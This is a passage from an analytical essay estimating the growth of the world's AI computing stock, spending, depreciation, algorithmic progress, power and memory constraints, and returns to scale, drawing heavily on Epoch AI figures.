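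The evidence for other companies is thinner. Epoch AI estimates sales of Google's chips from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a price based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The estimate for Amazon is the least certain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that two data centres with about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips held roughly half of all Trainium2s, and put the total at 2.5 million. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed. For the Chinese company Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which disagree widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, a quarter of the number in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. The difference hardly affects the world total, since even the higher number makes up only about 4% of the computing power sold that year.

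Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, but growth rates should be more reliable than these intervals suggest. For example, if the assumed prices are 20% too high in every year, the estimated stock is too small, but its growth rate is still right.

### The stock and the additions

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting Nvidia's results only up to October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) included the rest of the year and put the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

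The next table compares the stock with the additions to it. The rows for 2022 and 2023 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and those for 2024 and 2025 follow from its statements that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions grew 2.7-fold. The last row assumes that additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026.

| Year | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Growth of additions | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock |
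|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6-fold | 1.6 | – |
| 2024 | 5 | 3.9-fold | 6.7 | 4.2-fold |
| 2025 | 13 | 2.7-fold | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 (assumed) | 33 | 2.5-fold | 53 | 2.7-fold |

The AI capital stock was small when the boom began, so it is still growing faster than the additions to it. If the additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

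Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold. It describes this as growth in the world's total computing capacity, but quarterly sales measure additions to that capacity. Its newer figure of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 also measures additions. The longer trend is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales rose nearly sixfold, from about 91,000 to about 534,000 H100-equivalents.

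The longer trend is probably also a little too high because the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these companies' share of production was below 10% at the start of that year and expects little effect on the trend. In its quarterly table, however, they account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Much of that is Amazon's, because Epoch AI spreads Amazon's yearly total evenly over the quarters and so counts Trainium2 chips months before they became available.

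Growth slowed after 2023 by more than these problems can explain. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. It finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

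Google's chip shipments, by contrast, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than Nvidia and Google together added in all of 2022 and 2023.

Growth estimates for a single year can shift noticeably. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that additions grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Its quarterly data imply about 3.1-fold growth, because spending on chips rose 63% that year and average performance per dollar rose 91%, far above the 49% trend.

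Separate data show a similar pace. In Epoch AI's data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, while their cost and power use doubled each year. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster, by about fourfold a year in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated that rate from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But a single company can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, so OpenAI's growth is weaker evidence about the total.

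### Spending by the largest firms

Wachter and Wachter report that capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was flat in 2023, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. By the spring, the four largest spenders (all but Oracle) had announced plans to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). That is 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*. By October, Fitzgerald put their plans at $720–740 billion.

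The $410 billion for four firms in 2025 is higher than Wachter and Wachter's $381 billion for five, possibly because only some counts include equipment acquired through finance leases.

Capex is a poor guide to the growth of AI capital because it also pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary servers. Capex at the five firms stayed flat in 2023, but in Nvidia's roughly matching fiscal year, its revenue from AI hardware more than tripled, from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion. Similarly, Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's total capex rose only 7% between the second and third quarters of 2025, while capex at its cloud business rose 76%.

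IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (December 2025) estimated that AI would account for about 75% of the five firms' 2026 capex. Within months, its $600 billion forecast for total capex proved too low, and its estimate of the AI share may have been too low as well.

Some of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more equipment. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to more expensive components. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* that Meta raised its plans for 2026 to $125–145 billion partly for the same reason.

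The series also covers only the five firms, which owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their computing power therefore grew about 7% a year faster than the world's. Epoch AI expected AI capex by all firms to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

A narrower dollar measure counts only the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, spending on them was about $10 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Assuming 25% depreciation, the stock was roughly $150 billion at the end of 2024 and $310 billion a year later, so it doubled in 2025. The stock inferred from the five firms' total capex grew only 30% that year, largely because it started from $620 billion of capital that was mostly unrelated to AI.

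The growth in spending is consistent with the growth in computing power. Hyperscalers, the firms that run the largest cloud data centres, have been raising capex by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the annual growth factor Epoch AI finds for newly sold computing power. Over the longer run, chip performance per dollar has improved more slowly, by about 30% a year. At that rate, the same growth in spending would buy only 2.2 times as much computing power each year.

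### Failures, accounting lives and obsolescence

AI capital can lose value in three ways: chips break, firms write off their cost, and better chips make them less worth running.

Epoch AI assumes a chip typically lasts three to six years, but it doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. This has little effect so far. If owners had already scrapped every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, the stock at the end of 2025 would be only 8% smaller than the 20 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counts.

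More frequent chip failures would make the stock smaller but wouldn't slow its long-run growth. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year in the long run, but it is 6% smaller than it would be without failures if 10% of chips fail each year, and 14% smaller if 25% fail. Failures would matter much more if additions stopped growing, because a rising share of new chips would then only replace broken ones.

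An accounting life is the number of years over which a firm spreads the cost of its equipment. On $100 billion of chips, a three-year life means an expense of $33 billion a year and a six-year life means $17 billion, so a longer life raises reported profits in the early years without changing what the chips can do. Treating a life of three years as a loss of a third of the stock each year, and a life of six years as a loss of a sixth, gives the following dollar stocks:

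| Assumed life | Stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Stock from five firms' capex, end of 2026 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $290 billion | 2.0-fold | $1,250 billion | 69% |
| 4 years | $310 billion | 2.1-fold | $1,430 billion | 59% |
| 6 years | $320 billion | 2.1-fold | $1,760 billion | 46% |

The assumed life hardly affects the chip stock, because most of the chips are new. It affects the capex-based stock more, because a longer life implies more old capital at the start, so the same new spending produces less growth.

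How quickly a chip becomes obsolete depends on its use. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, and individual designs range from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Nvidia released the H100 in late 2022 and still sold chips of that generation in late 2025, so a late buyer could expect to use them for frontier training for only about a year. Owners can still use older chips for other work, such as running models for customers.

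Market prices suggest that old chips have held their value better than the one-third yearly loss implied by a 49% rise in performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the average price of a new H100 or H200 fell only 17% between 2023 and 2025, from about $30,700 to $25,600. The fall was small partly because the H200 is an H100 with more memory. In the first months of 2026, hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% because demand exceeded supply. A fixed depreciation rate can't capture these changes, so a 25% rate may be too high during a shortage and too low afterward.

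### Better algorithms

Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. Researchers usually measure these by how much less computing power it takes to train an equally capable model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, from a 2024 study.

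A newer estimate is at the top of that range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Comparing models from different years is difficult because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho and colleagues therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 test scores and the formula

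score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Even if two models never took the same test, researchers can compare them through other models that link their tests. They can then estimate how much less computing power later models need for the same capability.

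The sixfold figure is very uncertain. A more direct check in the paper's appendix gives estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but Ho and colleagues consider that method unreliable. A single scale also hides differences between kinds of work. Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

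Applying a figure like this to the whole AI capital stock raises two further problems. The figure measures training efficiency, whereas much of the stock runs finished models, which may become more efficient at a different rate. It also describes general-purpose models such as chatbots, while many AI chips do other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If half the stock became six times as efficient in a year and the other half didn't improve, the stock would become 3.5 times as efficient on average.

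### Growth rates in each unit

The table compares these measurements. Each row for effective compute shows 2.5-fold growth in computing power multiplied by a different estimate of algorithmic progress, assuming that owners use their chips at a constant rate.

| Unit | What is growing | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Capex of the four largest spenders, 2025 to 2026 | 1.8 | 15 months |
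| Dollars | Stock inferred from five firms' capex, 2026 | 1.6 | 18 months |
| Dollars | Stock of AI chips, 2025 | 2.1 | 12 months |
| Computing power | Newly sold chips, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power | Stock of chips, 2025 | 3.0 | 8 months |
| Effective compute | With algorithms improving 2-fold a year | 5 | 5 months |
| Effective compute | With algorithms improving 3-fold a year | 7.5 | 4 months |
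| Effective compute | With algorithms improving 6-fold a year | 15 | 3 months |

Another way to estimate growth in effective compute is to measure how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. Epoch AI finds that this cost has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Part of the drop comes from cheaper computing power, so this method can count hardware gains twice.

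Take the low end, a ninefold fall in cost. Chips that deliver 49% more performance per dollar account for a factor of 1.49, which leaves about 6 for everything else, mainly better algorithms. There are two correct ways to combine this with growth in the stock:

- Multiply growth in spending by the whole fall in cost: 1.7 × 9 = 15.
- Multiply growth in computing power by the part of the fall that hardware doesn't explain: 2.5 × 6 = 15.

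Multiplying growth in computing power by the whole fall in cost gives 2.5 × 9 = 22.5, which is too high by a factor of 1.49. Compounded over five years, that error would inflate the estimate more than sevenfold. The price of reaching a benchmark score can also fall without any gain in efficiency, if a developer cuts its profit margin.

In Kording and Marinescu's slower scenario, AI capital doubles every 24 months, or grows 1.4-fold a year. That is slower than any row in the table, though the capex-based dollar stock comes fairly close. In their faster scenario, it doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, which is faster than computing power has grown recently but slower than all three estimates for effective compute.

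Since they define AI capital as effective compute, their fast scenario of fourfold annual growth looks conservative for the present. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, algorithms need to improve only 1.6-fold a year to reach that rate, which is below the lowest estimate here. Ten doublings take five years in that scenario, but would take a little over four years if effective compute grew fivefold a year and about two and a half if it grew 15-fold. The 24-month scenario would require either a sharp slowdown in both chip sales and algorithmic progress, or algorithmic gains that mostly fail to carry over from benchmarks to paid work.

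## Whether the growth can continue

Each year, firms buy about 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before, because they spend about 70% more and each dollar buys about 49% more performance. Spending growth accounts for about 57% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and it eventually has to slow because spending comes out of income and can't outgrow the economy forever. Performance per dollar can keep rising for as long as engineers keep improving chips and suppliers don't raise prices by as much.

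### Spending as a share of GDP

Wachter and Wachter put the five largest firms' 2026 capex at $755 billion, about 2.4% of US GDP. The next table extends the capex figure at different growth rates, assuming GDP grows 5% a year in current dollars.

| Year | Capex grows 30% a year | Capex grows 70% a year | Capex doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
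| 2028 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| 2029 | 4.6% | 10% | 17% |
| 2030 | 5.6% | 17% | 32% |

If AI capex doubled every year, it would reach about a third of GDP by 2030. Western countries have historically saved about a fifth of their output to pay for all investment, including houses, roads and factories. Even if capex kept growing at its recent pace of 70% a year, it would use up most of those savings by 2030.

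Faster economic growth wouldn't do much to sustain the growth in capex. Real US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Even if output grew 30% a year, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's baseline, capex that doubled every year would still reach 13% of GDP by 2030. The firms sell worldwide, so capex could be compared with the larger world economy, but if capex grows 70% a year, it would reach the same percentages just two or three years later.

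Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at growth in computing power. To keep computing power growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

A slowdown in spending would take years to show fully in the stock of chips. The next table starts from the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, assuming none are retired.

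| End of year | Additions keep growing 2.5-fold | Flat spending, 49% better chips per dollar each year | Flat spending, 30% better chips per dollar each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 136 million | 102 million | 96 million |
| 2028 | 342 million | 175 million | 152 million |
| 2030 | 2,150 million | 447 million | 318 million |

If spending stayed flat after 2026, the stock would still grow six- to eightfold in four years, compared with 40-fold if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

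In the long run, the stock's growth rate is roughly the growth rate of performance per dollar plus that of income. If spending rises 2.5% a year after inflation, computing power grows 33–53% a year, doubling every 20 to 29 months. Kording and Marinescu's slower scenario, with a doubling every 24 months, falls within this range.

However, their scenarios are about effective compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow 4- to 4.6-fold annually once spending had slowed, at least as fast as in their six-month scenario. This is probably the best argument that rapid growth can outlast the investment boom. Its weakness is that researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. In *Compute Forecast* (2025), Dean projects that the leading AI company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments in 2027. If experiments are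 the bottleneck, slower growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress too.

### Who pays

In an earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI found that much larger training runs would be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Firms have since shown that willingness, and total AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year. But Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers leading the build-out now spend most of their operating profits on capex. To keep raising capex 70% a year, they would need profits that grow almost as fast, or much more debt.

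Some borrowers are already under strain. Baker (2026) reports in *High-Priced Chips in Warehouses* that Oracle sent a force majeure notice to delay some payments on a data centre in New Mexico, claiming that events beyond its control excused it from the contract. Its bonds were trading at yields close to 9%, which is typical of junk bonds. Baker is an economist who has long considered AI a bubble. Oracle is the smallest of the five big spenders, so its troubles are weak evidence of strain at Microsoft or Alphabet.

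Higher interest rates alone probably wouldn't stop the build-out, because AI equipment wears out fast. In Wachter and Wachter's model, each dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year, most of which covers depreciation. Raising the required return by one percentage point increases the 40 cents to 41 and reduces the stock of AI capital that firms want by only about 4%. Raising it by four points would reduce that stock by 13%. A bigger danger to the weaker firms is that lenders refuse to lend to them at all.

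AI developers' spending has grown faster than the hyperscalers'. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

Together that is about $90 billion a year. At 40 cents a year per dollar of capital, it would support about $225 billion of equipment, less than a quarter of what the industry is spending on AI in 2026 alone. It would support less once the data centres' owners had paid for electricity and staff. Revenue from advertising, other cloud customers and smaller developers has to cover the rest.

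The two companies can also grow faster than the industry. They used an estimated 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027 already implies that its growth will slow from threefold a year to about 2.5-fold.

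### Chips and memory

An AI chip consists of a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Advanced packaging joins them with very dense connections. According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory, not logic dies, limited production in 2025.

*Compute Forecast*, which Dean wrote for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, explains why logic dies could become the limit later. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so AI companies could expand quickly by taking capacity from phones and PCs. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that advanced capacity by 2027. After that, less capacity would be left to take, and Dean expects growth in chip production to fall from 65% a year to about 25%. With chips becoming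 35% more efficient each year, the amount of computing power produced would then grow 1.7-fold a year, however much firms were willing to spend.

Memory is already scarce worldwide, and CBS News' *Gadget prices have fallen for decades. Then AI happened* attributes the shortage to the race to build data centres. High-bandwidth memory is made of the same kind of chip as ordinary computer memory. Memory that cost $100 in the United States in late 2025 cost $300 by June 2026, according to The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026).

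New factories and machines take years to increase supply. Alderson writes in *What next for the compute crunch* that the memory maker SK Hynix has ordered $8 billion of production equipment that is unlikely to come online for another couple of years. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that he saw no relief until 2028, according to executives' remarks that Tunguz compiled in *What if we run out of capacity*.

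### Rising computer prices

US prices for computers and related equipment rose about 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 13.1%, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). Most models of AI and growth assume instead that computing gets cheaper.

Other official figures make this plausible:

- In the first quarter of 2026, the price index for business investment in computers rose from 104.3 to 107.8, or about 14% at an annual rate, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026).
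- Import prices for computers and parts rose at an annual rate of 22% in the same quarter, according to BEA's *Imports of goods* (2026).
- Consumer prices for computers and related devices rose 8.5% between June and September, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The 13.1% comes from the first estimate of third-quarter GDP, so later revisions may change it, but prices almost certainly rose. This reverses a very long trend. BEA's price index for business computers, which is set to 100 in 2017, was about 814,000 in 1959, so prices fell by an average of nearly 13% a year from 1959 to 2025. The fall had ended well before the recent jump, since the index was about 4% higher in 2025 than in 2017.

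These indices seem to contradict Epoch AI's finding that performance per dollar improves 49% a year. If the official 13.1% price rise applied to AI hardware, 70% more spending would buy only 1.5 times as much hardware, instead of 2.5 times. But the official index covers everything from laptops to servers, and although it adjusts for quality, it may miss part of the gain when a much faster chip replaces an older design. Epoch AI compares AI chips directly, so its figure is a better guide to computing power. But it leaves out the rest of the data centre, where ordinary memory and other components have become more expensive.

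Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, growth would rise from 30% to 36% after one year if hardware halved in price every 2.5 years, as they assume. If AI workers instead became 13% more expensive, growth would fall to 27.5%.

### Power and construction

By Dean's figures, the power a data centre needs per H100-equivalent falls about 19% a year, from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, AI's demand for electricity therefore doubles every year. From 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 60 gigawatts two years later. Dean expects about 50 of those gigawatts to be in the United States, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Two more doublings would bring the world total to 240 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of US generating capacity in 2025.

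Even a few percent of national capacity can be hard to supply, because the power has to be available where the chips are. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory "that I can't plug in", because it lacked finished buildings with power. A year later, Microsoft withdrew from a large data centre in the UK, officially because of difficulty arranging power and environmental approvals, according to Baker.

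Builders have so far built very large sites quickly. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, slightly faster than the computing power of newly sold chips has grown. But the largest projects can outbid others for workers and equipment, so the industry as a whole may not be able to match their pace. Baker mentions widespread reports that US businesses can't find construction workers.

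### Demand for AI work

Firms will keep building only if customers want the output. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran one large model, Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

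Whether the chips can meet demand depends on how much text the model has to read first. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, which is more typical of AI agents working on large software projects, they could write only 500 million. Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips would have plenty of capacity for short requests, but possibly already too little for long ones.

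Epoch AI also estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, demand would catch up with a supply five times as large in about a year and a half. However, the tenfold figure comes from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed. Providers can't process more than their chips allow, so supply must have kept up so far, probably through smaller models, better software and fuller use of the chips. Tokens also vary a lot in how much computation they need.

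Rationing and the 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 are better evidence of a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as weekly users of its coding assistant reached four million. In November 2026, Epoch AI still said that demand was outstripping supply.

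Baker argues the opposite, that firms have bought chips far ahead of need and are likely storing "hundreds of billions of dollars" worth in warehouses. Some chips are certainly waiting to be installed. But all the AI chips sold in 2025 cost about $196 billion, so Baker's figure would mean that at least a year's purchases at the 2025 level sat idle, which is hard to reconcile with rising rental prices.

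Revenue could stop growing even while computing power is scarce, because the price of AI work keeps falling. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has been growing faster than costs have been falling, so total spending rises. If customers buy ten times as many tokens in a year and the price per token falls to a quarter, revenue grows 150%, more than enough to support 70% growth in capex. If they buy only five times as many, revenue grows 25%. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), Baker argues that weak revenue growth will end the boom, because cheap Chinese models can do most of what customers need. Baker also says that AI companies' revenue growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter of 2026.

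### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Dean's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Dean expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year and the efficiency of each chip 1.35-fold. As a test of how well the stock can be predicted, the next table compares this forecast with Epoch AI's estimates, which are extended by assuming that additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

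| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates, extended |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million |
| Stock at the end of 2027 | 100 million | 136 million |

The forecast for 2025 came close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a stock of 8.5 million at the end of 2024, higher than Epoch AI's 6.7 million, but expected it to grow 2.1-fold when it tripled.

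Reaching 100 million H100-equivalents now looks easy. Firms would have to add 47 million in 2027, about 42% more than in 2026, and a 49% improvement in performance per dollar would be enough to do that without more spending.

Spending has exceeded Dean's forecast by more than computing power has. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year. That is up to two-thirds more than forecast for 2026, while the computing power added would be only about a third more. Part of the gap may be spending on buildings and power connections for chips that will arrive later. The rest would mean that the price of computing power has fallen more slowly than Dean expected.

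## How much intelligence a larger stock produces

The simplest projections assume that doubling AI capital doubles intelligence output. Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, divide computing power by the amount they think matches a human brain and count the result as workers. But much of the AI capital stock isn't doing work for customers, and the rest may have diminishing returns or have to wait for people to finish their share of the work.

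### Research, training and inference

AI developers use computing power to experiment with new methods, to train final models, and to run those models to answer requests, which is called inference. Only inference produces intelligence output straight away. Experiments and training raise later output by making models more capable or cheaper to run.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. R&D's share was higher in 2024, and experiments used more of the R&D computing power that year than final training runs did.

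A change in this split can make output grow faster or slower than the stock. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025. If inference's share rose from 40% to 50% over the year, computing power for inference grew fivefold. Such shifts can't speed up growth for long, because moving all the remaining R&D computing to inference would only double output, and OpenAI's models would stop improving.

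But competition also pushes developers to devote a larger share of their computing power to training. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer whose total computing power grows only fourfold a year has to keep raising that share to keep up.

### Capacity to run AI agents

H100-equivalents measure how many operations a chip can perform per second, but inference speed also depends on how fast the chip can read data from memory. Epoch AI illustrates this by modeling one rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6. The parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack has to read all of them for every token it generates, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A single reading can serve many users, so each user accounts for less of that time as more users share the rack.

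Suppose each of B users sends a request of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens. The calculations take 1.5 milliseconds per user. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds for the whole group, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user. The rack can calculate and move data at the same time, so the total is whichever takes longer:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

With fewer than 869 users, memory limits output, so a chip that calculates faster would produce nothing extra. Calculation becomes the limit above 869 users. Real racks produce less than the formula predicts. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, it found that chips reached about 65% of their theoretical calculating speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed, which cut the estimated output by more than a third.

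AI agents load chips differently than chatbots do. An agent writing software works in many rounds, and in each one the model must take account of a long history of files and earlier steps. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, added agentic coding to its public hardware tests, which previously relied on single requests.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. Combining the index with chip sales gives the chips' total capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents.

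So a projection based on operations per second would have missed more than half of that year's growth in capacity. The gap may narrow. Epoch AI's rack model implies slower growth of 3.4-fold a year over the longer run, because memory speed is growing faster than calculating speed, so calculating speed eventually sets the limit. Both figures assume that developers use all of the hardware for inference.

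### Returns to scale

In Kording and Marinescu's model, once AI does every intelligence task, intelligence output equals AI capital raised to the power θ. The table shows how much a year's growth in AI capital raises intelligence output for different values of θ. The first column uses the growth of newly sold computing power, and the second uses the growth of agentic capacity. The third assumes that algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, so 2.5-fold growth in computing power becomes 7.5-fold growth in effective compute.

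| θ | AI capital grows 2.5-fold | AI capital grows 4.6-fold | AI capital grows 7.5-fold | Five years of 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 2.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 6.6-fold | 74-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold |

At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock of AI capital doubles ten times in about seven and a half years. If θ is 0.94, diminishing returns hardly matter, and those ten doublings multiply intelligence output 676-fold. If θ is 0.2, intelligence output grows about 20% a year and takes about 35 years to increase by the same factor.

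Kording and Marinescu take their θ of 0.94 from professional services, but they justify a θ below 1 partly with scaling laws. These are formulas fitted to the performance of similar models trained with different amounts of computation. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the exponents are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, although one study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) found 0.6. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much computation improves performance by only 26%.

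That is far from 0.94 because scaling laws describe how much better one model does on a test when it receives more training. Extra inference capacity can instead run more copies of an existing model. If one copy can review a contract, a thousand copies can review a thousand contracts, which would put θ close to 1. The figure from professional services may even be too low for this if it describes individual firms, because an industry can also grow by adding firms.

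The scaling-law exponents matter more if the remaining work is too hard for existing models, however many copies are running. Even then, a small gain in performance can produce a lot more finished work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and any mistake ruins the job. If error rates follow the same law, ten times as much training cuts mistakes by 21%, to 0.79% of steps. The agent would then finish 45% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%, and nearly twice as many 300-step jobs (9% instead of 5%).

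General measures of capability don't settle the question either. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024. On the kind of scale that Ho and colleagues use, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of passing a given test by a constant factor, so steady gains in points mean exponential growth in the odds. The returns to exponentially growing computation therefore look strongly diminishing when measured in points but may not when measured in odds, and neither unit measures the quantity of work.

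### The record of AI research

Douglas and Verstyuk make one of the few long-run comparisons of computing capital with an intelligence output. Over roughly five decades, computing capital doubled about every two years, while the number of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. Computing capital therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of papers and patents, which suggests an exponent of 0.2. This estimate matches the 0.20 they calculate separately from payrolls in research organisations.

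But the simple ratio gives computing all the credit. Their full equation also includes researchers:

research output = A × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

If computing alone explains a doubling of papers every ten years, growth in the number of researchers explains none of it. If the number of researchers grew 3% a year and A, the productivity of research, stayed constant, the growth in papers would imply an exponent of only about 0.13 for computing.

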